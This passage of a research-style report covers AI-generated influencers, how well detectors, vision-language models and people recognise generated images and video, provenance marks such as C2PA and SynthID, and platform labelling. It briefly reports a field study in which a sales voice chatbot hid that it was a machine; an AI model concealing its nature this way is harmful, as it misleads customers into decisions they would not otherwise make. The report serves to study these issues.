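Individual creators have lost views to copies of their videos, but it is much harder to show that synthetic performers have reduced creators' incomes in general. The closest evidence is a study by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou of freelancers on the job site Upwork before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, monthly jobs fell by 2% and earnings by 5.2% for freelancers in the most exposed occupations, such as writing and editing, relative to those in less exposed ones. The researchers found similar effects on visual work after image generators appeared. But influencers sell access to an audience as well as pictures, and brands may be slower to replace that access. Measuring the effect on their incomes would require data on many creators' sponsorships over several years, which brands and agencies usually keep private.

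Audiences react differently to virtual influencers than to human ones. *Real Talk, Virtual Faces* (Chaudhry, Benabderrahmane and Rahwan, 2026) compared 69,498 English-language YouTube comments on three virtual influencers, including Lil Miquela, and three human creators with similar subjects and numbers of subscribers. Software classified 12.5% of the comments on the virtual influencers as negative, compared with 6.7% for the humans. About 18% of the comments on the virtual influencers discussed their artificial identity. Appearance came up about equally often for both groups, in 17% and 16% of comments.

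With only three pairs, one unpopular character or one well-liked person could account for much of the gap, and Chaudhry and colleagues do not claim that being virtual caused it. Most people who watch a video never comment. The comments also reveal little about viewers who were deceived, since people can't object to an artificial identity they haven't noticed.

Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) ran a field experiment on sales calls by a Chinese financial company to more than 6,200 customers. A voice chatbot that did not reveal it was a machine sold as much as skilled human staff. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Many customers would evidently have decided differently had they known, and the same may be true of people who buy supplements from an AI-generated doctor. The comparison is limited, though, because a cold call about a loan is very different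 from following someone on Instagram for months.

Mariska Kleemans and colleagues (2018) showed 144 Dutch girls aged 14 to 18 Instagram photographs of other girls, either as taken or retouched to make the bodies slimmer and the skin smoother. Those who saw the retouched versions felt worse about their own bodies, especially if they often compared themselves with others. They noticed the filters but not the reshaped bodies, and thought the pictures were realistic. Generated influencers may have a similar effect, since generators tend to produce regular, attractive faces. However, the experiment measured the participants' feelings only straight after viewing, and human influencers already post retouched pictures, so generated ones could add little harm.

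## How well can software recognise generated people?

Platforms receive far too many pictures for people to check, so limiting these harms requires software for at least the first sorting. Detectors often score above 90% on pictures from generators like those in their training data. They do much worse on pictures from newer generators and on pictures that have been shared through a social app. Where generated people are rare, most of the pictures that even a good detector flags show real people.

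### Four ways to judge a picture

The oldest detectors look for traces that a generator leaves in the pixels. Some are visible, such as the merged earrings of early GAN faces, while others are statistical. Many of the statistical traces arise when GANs and most diffusion models enlarge a small grid of numbers into a picture. They do this in steps, filling in new pixels from their neighbours by the same rule each time, which can leave a faint pattern that repeats every few pixels. A Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, makes the pattern easier to find. In a picture 512 pixels wide, a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels occurs 512 / 8 = 64 times across the width, so it appears as a spike at frequency 64. NPR, a detector from 2024, looks for such patterns by comparing neighbouring pixels. *EviDet* (2026) notes that NPR could recognise pictures from other generators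 after training on a single GAN.

Another kind of detector relies on a large vision model such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures and their captions. CLIP turns any picture into a list of numbers, typically about a thousand, that describes its content and style. The detector's developers leave CLIP unchanged and train only a simple formula on top of it:

probability that the picture is generated = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · f + b))

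Here f is the list of numbers, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. If each list had only two numbers, f = (0.9, 0.2), w = (3, −1) and b = −1 would give 2.7 − 0.2 − 1 = 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 82%. Utkarsh Ojha, Yuheng Li and Yong Jae Lee proposed this method in 2023. According to *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026), it worked better on unfamiliar generators than networks trained end to end for the task.

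Reconstruction methods test a picture with a generator's own parts. Stable Diffusion and similar models contain one network, E, that compresses a picture and another, D, that expands it again. AEROBLADE, a detector from 2024, runs the picture x through both and measures how much it changes:

error = distance between x and D(E(x))

One way to detect a generated picture is to encode it with an image generator's autoencoder, decode it again, and measure how much it changes. A picture that the same decoder produced changes little, because it already has the kind of detail that the decoder can make. A photograph usually changes more, so a low error suggests that the picture is generated. An earlier method, DIRE, adds noise to the picture, uses a diffusion model to remove it, and trains a classifier on the differences between the original and the result.

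Some detectors check how closely an image generator can rebuild a picture. They work best with the generator that made the picture, but companies such as Google and OpenAI don't release theirs. A photograph with a plain background is also easy to rebuild, so it can be mistaken for a generated one. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes newer versions that correct for plain backgrounds, but finds that people can deliberately alter pictures to mislead all detectors of this type.

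The newest approach is to ask a general vision-language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whether a picture is real. These models need no special training for the task and can use their knowledge of the world. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire. Kimi-K3 rejected it partly because the sign had survived the real wildfire, while GPT-5.6-sol accepted it because the lighting and terrain fitted a fire. Such knowledge is less useful against persona accounts, because there are no facts about an invented woman that could contradict a picture of her in a café.

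### Why new generators defeat old detectors

A detector learns the traces that generators leave in its training pictures, and each family of generators leaves different ones. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) trained the detector NPR and several others only on real photographs and pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of generated pictures caught and the share of real ones accepted, so guessing scores 50%. NPR scored 99.6% on new pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 56.7% on pictures from VQDM, a generator that works differently. On Chameleon, a collection of realistic AI pictures from image-sharing sites, NPR accepted 99.9% of the real pictures but caught only 4.6% of the generated ones, because they lacked the traces it had learned.

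Some detectors score highly for reasons that have little to do with whether an image is generated. If the real photographs are compressed and the generated ones are not, a detector can score almost perfectly by recognising compression. *EviDet* cites research that found this kind of bias in some benchmarks.

Detectors built on recent vision models do much better. Trained on the same pictures as NPR, the simple formula on top of Meta's DINOv3 averaged 94.0% on four collections from social media and forums, against 56.0% for NPR. Zhou and colleagues think this is because the web pictures used to train DINOv3 itself already included many generated ones. To test this, they tried a version of DINOv3 trained only on satellite images. It caught 12.1% of the generated pictures in Chameleon, while the web version caught 89.5%. The test isn't conclusive, because satellite images also lack faces, rooms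 and streets.

If Zhou and colleagues are right, these detectors will lose accuracy on generators that appear after the vision model's training. So far the loss seems moderate. On pictures from nine recent generators, including Google's Nano Banana and GPT-4o's image function, the DINOv3 detector scored 86.4%, while NPR scored 61.9%.

Partly generated pictures are harder to detect. When AI had redrawn only one region of a photograph, the DINOv3 detector caught 45% to 61% of the edited images, depending on the editing model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the untouched area obscures the signal from the altered part. The same could happen when an operator puts an invented face on a real woman's video, though this test did not include face swaps.

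### What an app does to the evidence

Platforms shrink and compress uploaded pictures, which removes much of what trace detectors need. JPEG, the usual format, cuts a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from smooth to very fine. It then rounds the amount of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a step size, which is larger for fine patterns and lower quality settings. If a generator's trace adds 8 units of one fine pattern, a step of 2 preserves it, but a step of 20 rounds it to 0. *FAIR* (2026) therefore treats compression as a hard test for any detector that depends on fine texture. Resizing also damages traces, because it blends neighbouring pixels.

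*Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compares five detectors as JPEG quality falls. GAPL, one of the better ones, dropped from 91.3% balanced accuracy at quality 100 to 74.7% at quality 30. The paper's own method, CuRe, dropped only from 92.8% to 90.4%, so a detector can stay accurate on compressed images. But CuRe's developers ran the test themselves and altered the images in only one way at a time, whereas a picture on a real platform may be altered in several ways.

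The researchers behind *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) came closer to real conditions. They sent 10,000 real and 10,000 generated pictures through services including Facebook, Instagram, X, WhatsApp and Tinder, between two and six times each. Zhou and colleagues used this collection to test detectors on the original files and on the copies that came out of the apps:

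| Detector | Generated pictures caught, original files | Generated pictures caught, after the apps | Real pictures wrongly flagged, after the apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 74.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| DDA | 89.5% | 53.2% | 6.7% |
| Formula on SigLIP 2 | 93.1% | 70.4% | 51.0% |
| Formula on DINOv3 | 93.0% | 71.2% | 2.0% |

After pictures had passed through the apps, the detector NPR flagged almost nothing, so it wrongly flagged almost no real ones. The detector built on SigLIP 2, a Google vision model, labelled half of the real pictures as generated. A platform can avoid some of the damage from compression by checking each file beforehand, unless the file has already been through another app.

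### Clips of people talking

The most thorough recent test on video is DF26, which Shykula and colleagues published in September 2026. It contains 2,420 generated clips and 271 real ones, all showing one person speaking. The real clips are 100 informal talks to the camera, 100 studio interviews and 71 official statements. The generated clips come from four commercial and three open-weight generators. Every clip lasts five seconds at the same resolution, without sound or visible text, so software can't identify the generated ones by a logo or by their length.

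About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged 30 muted clips per session. A third of the clips came from DF26 and the rest from two other deepfake collections. The volunteers caught 52.6% of DF26's generated clips and recognised 76.0% of the real ones. In the other two collections, they caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes.

Shykula and colleagues describe the volunteers' 52.6% detection rate as near chance, which slightly understates their performance. The volunteers flagged only 24.0% of the real clips, giving a d′ of about 0.77, so they had some ability to tell real clips from generated ones. The exception was LTX 2.3 when it continued a real video's first frame. Volunteers flagged 25.2% of those clips, about the same rate as for real footage, so they probably couldn't tell the two apart. The cruder fakes from the other collections may also have made the DF26 clips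 seem more real by comparison.

Nine published detectors mostly did badly too. DFD-FCG had an AUROC of 94.3% on an older benchmark, Celeb-DF++, but only 49.8% on DF26, no better than guessing. The best of the nine, GenD-PE, reached 69.7%. On clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, a detector called Effort scored 13.6%, meaning it usually rated generated clips as more real than genuine ones.

All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of real videos in which software had altered or replaced a face. The altered face may not quite match its surroundings, a clue that fully generated scenes lack. To test how much the training data mattered, the team retrained GenD-PE on clips of official statements from one open-weight generator at a time, then tested it on the other two kinds of clip. Average AUROC rose from 76.0% to 82.3% after training on HunyuanVideo 1.5, hardly changed with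 Wan 2.2 (76.6%), and fell to 72.3% with LTX 2.3.

Results differ widely between generators, which the averages do not show. The table shows the results of the most successful retraining, which used HunyuanVideo, next to the share of clips that people recognised as generated. For the three open-weight models at the bottom, it covers only the clips that started from a real first frame.

| Generator | Clips that people caught | GenD-PE's AUROC, old training data | GenD-PE's AUROC, retrained |
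|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5% | 66.5% | 96.8% |
| Wan 2.6 | 75.2% | 88.3% | 93.1% |
| Kling 3.0 | 58.5% | 71.0% | 69.9% |
| Veo 3.1 | 47.5% | 76.6% | 95.6% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 46.0% | 68.5% | 83.2% |
| Wan 2.2 | 33.6% | 69.1% | 65.8% |
| LTX 2.3 | 25.2% | 86.5% | 67.0% |

Retraining the detector nearly solved the problem for three of the four commercial generators, but it did not help with Kling and made detection of LTX clips much worse. Nobody could have predicted this pattern from the generators' names or makers. The retraining set had only 71 generated clips, so a larger and more varied one might work considerably better. The LTX clips that fooled people most often were among the easier ones for the original detector, which suggests that people and software use different clues. DF26 includes no generator released after March 2026, and several better ones have come out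 since.

### Asking a general model

General models have improved quickly at judging still portraits. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 198 portraits from the online game in which 1,667 adults had averaged 85%. The portraits were 66 photographs and two generated versions of each, one from ChatGPT and one from Imagen 3. Each model received four labelled examples and then judged the portraits one at a time, much as the players had done.

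The best of 14 models tested in June 2026 only matched adults in their twenties and thirties at telling generated portraits from photographs. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, one of five models released about four weeks later, scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. Anthropic's claude-fable-5 caught all 132 generated portraits but wrongly labelled 15 of the 66 photographs as generated.

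| Judge | Generated portraits caught | Real photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | 87.1% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| claude-fable-5 | 100% | 22.7% | 88.6% |
| All 1,667 adults | 84.7% | 14.3% | 85.2% |
| claude-opus-4.8 | 96.2% | 68.2% | 64.0% |
| llama-4-maverick | 18.2% | 1.5% | 58.3% |

claude-fable-5 separated real pictures from AI-generated ones better than gpt-5.6-sol, with a d′ of 3.41 against 3.13, but its balanced accuracy was lower because it answered "AI" too often. Someone using an ordinary detector could correct this by raising the cut-off, but a user who receives only a one-word verdict cannot.

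When Kim and colleagues ran the test six times with different labelled examples, about a quarter of a model's verdicts changed at least once, on average. Some of this variation was random, since verdicts also changed when they repeated identical prompts. In one run gpt-5.6-sol scored only 84.5%.

The models' reasons for their verdicts were not much help either. The most common reason was skin or surfaces that looked too smooth. On generated portraits, answers that mentioned smoothness were right more often than average, but on real photographs they were right less often, by 78 percentage points. Models mostly mentioned smoothness when their verdict was "AI", whether or not that verdict was correct.

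The portraits came from the July 2025 versions of only two generators. They had been on the public web since August 2025, so some models may have been trained on them. Other pictures have been much harder to recognise. Yu and colleagues collected 600 generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many as evidence for news claims, and 638 related photographs. On these, gpt-5.6-sol caught 40.5% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the photographs. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash did best of the 24 systems, catching 60.0% of the AI images and wrongly flagging 1.6% of the photographs. Ten specialised image detectors caught 27.6% on average and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the photographs. One of them had averaged 95.0% balanced accuracy on eight earlier benchmarks but scored 60.6% on this set.

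Some of this gap arises because many of the pictures were real photographs in which AI had changed a detail. Yu and colleagues had the originals of 20 edited pictures, and for 17 of these, most systems accepted both versions as real. General models also relied on text around the picture. When cropping removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, and a description of the claim from 12 posts, the models' average detection rate on those posts fell by 45 percentage points.

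A model that rarely flags real photographs as generated may simply flag few images of any kind. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested four models on pictures of damaged goods and other everyday evidence. None of the models flagged any of 200 real photographs, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the pictures from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, one of the strongest generators in the test. The four models tended to make the same mistakes, so checking with a second model would add little. People's mistakes were largely unrelated to the models', so a person would be more useful as a second check.

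### Tools that anyone can use

For *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), The New York Times ran more than 1,000 scans on over a dozen detectors and chatbots of the kind a suspicious user is likely to try. Many recognised a simple generated picture of two people laughing, but ChatGPT, which had made the picture moments earlier, did not. The tools struggled more with complex scenes and mostly missed real photographs that AI had altered. They were better at recognising real pictures than generated ones, and few could analyse video.

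NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five commercial detection tools on 15 genuine news photographs of the war with Iran (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*). Of the 75 results, 10 (13.3%) wrongly labelled a photograph as AI-generated. ScamAI was wrong about 6 of the 15 photographs, while Hive and Sightengine made no mistakes. But Sightengine caught only 5 of 15 photographs that AI had altered enough to change their meaning. Two of the companies that make the tools blamed low resolution or compression for false alarms.

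The team also had AI make small cosmetic changes to the photographs, such as better lighting and a blurred background. Depending on the detector, between 27% and 93% of the edited photographs were labelled AI-generated. One detector could therefore flag a retouched holiday photo that another would label genuine. In 2026, social media users exploited such an error by citing a score of 96.9% from Hive as proof that a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was fake. A light edit to the background had apparently caused the error.

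Fifteen photographs are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A tool that wrongly flags 18% of real photographs still has about a 5% chance (0.82¹⁵) of making no mistakes on 15 of them, so a perfect score rules out only rates above roughly 18%, at 95% confidence. A tool would need a perfect score on about 300 photographs to rule out rates above 1%.

### Why most flags can be wrong

The false positive rate matters so much because a platform checks mostly real pictures. The share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f:

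share of flags that are correct = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a platform checks a million pictures, 0.05% of them generated, which is about the share that Ricker and colleagues found among Twitter profile pictures in 2023. The detector catches 90% of generated pictures and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. Of the 500 generated pictures it flags 450, and of the 999,500 real ones it flags 9,995. Only about 4% of its flags are correct. The same detector looks much better where generated pictures are more common:

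| Share of pictures that are generated | Correct flags per million pictures | Wrong flags per million pictures | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |
| 25% | 225,000 | 7,500 | 97% |

Better detection hardly helps at the lowest base rate. If claude-fable-5 performed as it did on the portraits, it would flag all 500 generated pictures and about 227,000 real ones, so about 0.2% of its flags would be correct. The same calculation gives about 3% for gpt-5.6-sol.

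If 0.05% of pictures are generated, a detector that catches 90% of them must wrongly flag no more than about one real picture in 20,000 for 90% of its flags to be correct. Confirming a rate that low would take about 60,000 real photographs with no wrong flags, but most of these tests used only a few hundred.

### Removal, review queues and appeals

At the lowest base rate, automatic removal would take down 9,995 real pictures along with 450 generated ones. Raising the cut-off would reduce the number of real pictures removed, but more generated ones would stay up. If the detector caught only half of the generated pictures and wrongly flagged one real picture in 20,000, it would make 250 correct flags and about 50 wrong ones. Even a correct flag doesn't prove that anyone broke a rule, since platforms allow properly labelled AI pictures, so adding a label or questioning the account's owner is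 usually more fitting than removal.

Sending every flag to a human reviewer would be expensive. *LAID* (Chivaran and Ni, 2025) cites estimates that people post between 1.8 billion and 14 billion images a day on major platforms. At the lower figure, the detector in the example would produce almost 19 million flags a day. If each took 30 seconds to review, the platform would need nearly 20,000 people working eight-hour shifts, and one in every 23 pictures they looked at would be generated. Judging by how people score on well-chosen portraits, the reviewers couldn't reliably recognise the generated pictures from the images alone either.

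A second automatic check of the flagged pictures would shorten the queue. General models cost too much to run on every picture. At gpt-5.6-sol's list price of $5 per million input tokens (the units in which companies charge for text and images), checking 1.8 billion pictures would cost $9 million a day if each picture used 1,000 tokens. Checking only the 10,445 flagged in every million would cost about $52 per million pictures. If the model did as well as it did on portraits, it would keep 392 of the 450 correct flags and about 151 of the 9,995 wrong ones, so 72% of the remaining flags would be correct.

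That calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Both might wrongly flag a heavily retouched selfie, for example, in which case the real share would be lower. The estimate of gpt-5.6-sol's false positive rate is also based on only one mistake in 66 photographs.

Chivaran and Ni also tested small networks that need little computing power for the first check, and found that some come close to perfect accuracy. But they trained and tested them on pictures from the same eight generators, which is much easier than recognising pictures from a new generator.

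A platform could also use the detector only where generated people are more common, such as among accounts that other users have reported. If 5% of the pictures there were generated and the false positive rate stayed at 1%, then 83% of flags would be correct. That rate might rise, since people probably report accounts whose pictures look too perfect, and some of those belong to real models.

People whose pictures a detector wrongly flags need a way to appeal that doesn't depend on the same software. Running an ordinary detector again on the same file gives the same score, and a general model might change its answer for no good reason. An explanation such as "the skin looks too smooth" is also hard to rebut. The reviewer has to consider evidence from outside the picture. Most people may never appeal, and if one in ten did, about 9,000 of the 9,995 wrongly flagged pictures in the example would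 stay down.

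## Can marks and labels show which images are generated?

A company that runs an image generator can have its software mark each file as generated. A platform can then read the mark instead of using a detector to guess from the pixels. But for viewers to benefit, the mark must still be in the file when someone uploads the picture, and the platform must check for it and show a label.

When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of an invented woman in a café to post on Instagram, OpenAI's software adds a signed statement to the file and an invisible watermark to the pixels. OpenAI says the statement carries more information, but the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

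### A signed statement in the file

The statement follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, the software first records details such as which tool made the picture and that the source was an AI model. It then computes a hash, a short code calculated from the file, leaving out the part that will hold the statement. With the common hash function SHA-256, the code is 64 characters long, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. The software then signs the statement and the hash together with a secret key that only OpenAI has.

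Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The checking software computes the hash again from the picture, and if the new hash differs from the signed one, the picture has changed since OpenAI signed it. A valid signature shows who made the statement about this exact file, but not that the statement is true, so the checker also needs a list of trusted signers.

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets news industry standards, has a much simpler mark. Its Digital Source Type is a text field in a photo's metadata, stored with details such as the caption and the photographer's name, and one of its standard terms means that an AI model made the picture. The field is unsigned, so anyone can add, change or delete it without a trace. According to IPTC, Meta AI used this unsigned field in March 2026, while OpenAI and Google put the same terms inside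 a signed C2PA statement.

### A signal in the pixels

The watermark on the café picture is SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed and OpenAI adopted in 2026. An older, simpler kind of watermark shows how software can read a change too faint to see. In a grey picture with 250,000 pixels, software follows a secret pattern to make about half the pixels brighter by one step out of 255 and the rest darker by one step. To read the mark, it subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 according to the same pattern, and adds up the results.

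If pixels typically differ from the average by 50 steps, the light and dark areas of an unmarked picture mostly cancel out, leaving a sum of roughly 50 × √250,000 = 25,000 above or below zero. The mark adds 1 at every pixel, or 250,000 in total, which is ten times as much.

SynthID replaces the fixed pattern with two neural networks. As Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe it, an encoder f takes a finished picture x and returns a copy with small changes, and a decoder g judges whether a picture has the mark. In simplified form, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

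average of loss(g(t(f(x))), "marked") + loss(g(t(x)), "unmarked"), while the difference between x and f(x) stays below ε

The term t is a random everyday change, such as cropping, compression or a photo filter. Because the decoder has to give the right answer after the change, the networks learn a signal that survives it. A larger ε would make the mark sturdier but easier to see. Adding a message to the mark, such as a code for the service that made the picture, also makes it harder to keep the mark both sturdy and invisible. Members of the team tested invisibility by viewing the marked and unmarked versions side by side and trying to pick the marked one. They wanted scores within 10 percentage points of the 50% they would get by guessing.

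Like a detector, the decoder needs a cut-off for deciding whether a picture is marked. Gowal and colleagues compared watermarking systems at the cut-off where each wrongly finds a mark in 0.1% of unmarked pictures. A platform that checked every upload would need a much stricter cut-off.

### How a picture loses its marks

If the person with the café picture posts a screenshot of it, the new file shows the same image but has neither the signed statement nor the IPTC field. Software also often drops metadata by accident. C2PA recommends that programs attach a new signed statement at important moments, such as when someone exports a picture from an editor, but only programs that support the standard can do this.

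A watermark usually survives a screenshot, but other changes can make it undetectable. A September 2026 review of these tools by the European broadcasters' association (EBU, 2026) warned that heavy compression, filters or edits can defeat SynthID, and the association's staff saw the check fail on a photograph of a screen. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal. In July, Reuters found that Meta's checker missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta said the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal.

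Platforms also remove marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues posted generated pictures and clips as a test, then downloaded them. Most of the metadata was gone, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checkers read had survived. Only TikTok consistently wrote its AI label into the downloaded file. If someone saves the café picture from Instagram and posts it elsewhere, the next platform will probably find no metadata.

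Other pictures never had a mark. Files from the video company Luma carried only a visible logo. With an open-weight model such as MiniMax H3, the user runs the software and decides whether to add a mark. Developers can build the mark into the generator itself, which makes it harder to leave out. Gowal and colleagues rejected this approach for Google because each model might then need its own decoder. Even then, users can alter a model they have downloaded.

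### What platforms label

Indicator ran the first broad test in autumn 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which labelled only 169 of them (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos from its own in-app tool.

In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC's analysis of the results suggests that each platform was looking for different marks:

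| Platform | Share labelled | Marks it appeared to read |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA, but not the plain IPTC field |
| Pinterest | 67% | The IPTC field and OpenAI's C2PA statements, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About half | C2PA from OpenAI, but not Meta's IPTC field |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's IPTC field |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | The IPTC field, but not C2PA |

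LinkedIn labelled everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest labelled images from OpenAI and Meta but not Google, because Google used a more complex version of the C2PA standard. If Indicator used the three companies' tools about equally, this explains why both platforms labelled two-thirds of the images. The choice of which marks to read doesn't fully explain Instagram's poor result. If a third of its 105 images came from Meta AI, it missed more than half of those as well. Indicator also found that results varied with the device used to upload the images.

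Platforms have improved since then. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues asked ten AI tools for a lifelike picture and video of a person walking down the street. They uploaded the 17 resulting files without editing them and looked for labels a day later:

| AI tool | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Grok | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
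| OpenAI | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| CapCut | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Adobe | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Meta AI | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | not tested |
| Runway | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | not tested |
| HappyHorse | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Luma | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Kling AI | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 14 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 7 of 17 | 5 of 8 |

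The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%). Instagram went from worst to best, apparently because it had started to read C2PA. The OpenAI files had more kinds of mark than almost any others, yet TikTok and YouTube labelled none of them. Instagram and YouTube each labelled a Luma file in which the researchers found no machine-readable mark. YouTube has had an in-house detector since May 2026, which may be how it recognised the file. The test used only one or two files per tool, so a single upload that went wrong could change any of these results.

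Labels are rarer on what people actually post. Of the 43 deepfakes the same team found by searching for words such as "war" and "flood", 14 (33%) had a platform's AI label. Some labels are also easy to miss. Instagram showed 60% of its AI labels directly on the post, and YouTube showed 82%. Viewers had to open the description to find the rest.

Platforms can also label too much. Meta changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI info" after users complained that Meta was flagging their real photographs. YouTube lets creators remove a label that came from its in-house detector, but not one based on a more reliable signal. This seems sensible because the detector can only estimate whether content is AI-generated.

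### What labels do to viewers

Labels make people less likely to believe that a generated picture shows something real. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half with real news photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI pictures, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Each label lowered people's belief that the event had happened by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

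The experiment also tested whether people trust unlabelled pictures more once they have seen labels on others, and they did, by 0.019. For real photographs the increase was 0.024. For unlabelled AI pictures it was 0.011, which is too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. Whether labels make unlabelled fakes more convincing is therefore still uncertain, but these estimates allow a rough calculation of how much it would matter. If a platform labels a share p of its fakes, average belief in them changes by

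−0.091 × p + 0.011 × (1 − p)

This is negative, so labels help overall, when p is above about 11%. If belief in unlabelled fakes rises by the full 0.019, the threshold is about 17%. At Instagram's 14% in March, the two effects would have roughly cancelled out. Labelling a third of fakes would lower average belief by about 0.02. The rise in belief in unlabelled fakes might also be smaller on a platform where labels are rare, since half of the AI pictures in the experiment had one.

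*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labelling only some AI-generated content made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels also made people less willing to believe and share posts whose claims were true.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge the claims in 24 news posts. People rejected false claims with AI pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture was labeled and 82.1% when it was not. But people in the groups that saw labels were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI pictures. Their overall ability to tell true claims from false ones fell slightly, from a d′ of 0.47 to 0.41. They seem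 to have treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true, although it only describes how someone made the picture.

These experiments used news posts, but viewers of a persona account have to decide whether to trust a person. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which people read Airbnb profiles that humans had written. Telling them that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed the set mixed human and AI profiles. Social feeds do mix the two, so an AI label on a persona probably lowers trust.

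People may be influenced by a video even when they know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made an AI video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing that someone had seen her eating meat. Without a warning, 88% of viewers believed the confession because of the video. When a warning said the video was a deepfake, 56% still did. Among the 30 people who saw the warning and agreed the video was fake, half still relied on it.

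This result may overstate the problem because the influencer was fictional. Some participants may have answered as if they were discussing a film, where a character can be guilty even though the actor is not. Followers of an openly artificial influencer may think similarly, which could be harmless if she is telling a story but not if she is recommending a supplement.

In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 people found more detailed labels more transparent but engaged with the posts just as much. *Unspectacular Feed* cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Someone running a persona therefore has a reason not to disclose AI use, even where the rules require it.

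### What a missing mark means

Many AI companies now offer a checker that looks for their own marks. In August 2026, after new laws in California and the EU began to require such tools, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for them at 13 companies. Seven companies had none, and only one of the other six had a checker that recognised all the pictures from its own generator.

Even a checker that worked perfectly would detect only some generated images. OpenAI's tool, for example, can detect an image only if OpenAI's software processed it and a supported signal remains. A "no signal" result could therefore mean that the image is a real photograph, that it came from another company's generator, or that it came from OpenAI's and has lost its marks.

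A mark that is present is much better evidence than a missing one. Google's watermark in the profile pictures of the Goose accounts, for example, was a strong sign that AI had been involved. A watermark doesn't prove that the person is invented, because someone may have used an AI tool to edit a real photograph. Gowal and colleagues also list forgery, in which an attacker adds a watermark to a genuine picture, as a threat they have to guard against.

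A missing mark doesn't prove that a picture is real. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pictures are generated and 30 of those still have a mark. Of the 970 unmarked pictures, 20 are generated, or about 2%, compared with 5% of all the pictures. The missing mark makes it a little less likely that a picture is generated, but only if the people who post generated pictures don't try to hide where the pictures came from. If all 50 came from operators who used tools that write no mark, which is the more realistic case for a suspicious account, the share among unmarked pictures would still be 5%.

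### Certifying photographs instead

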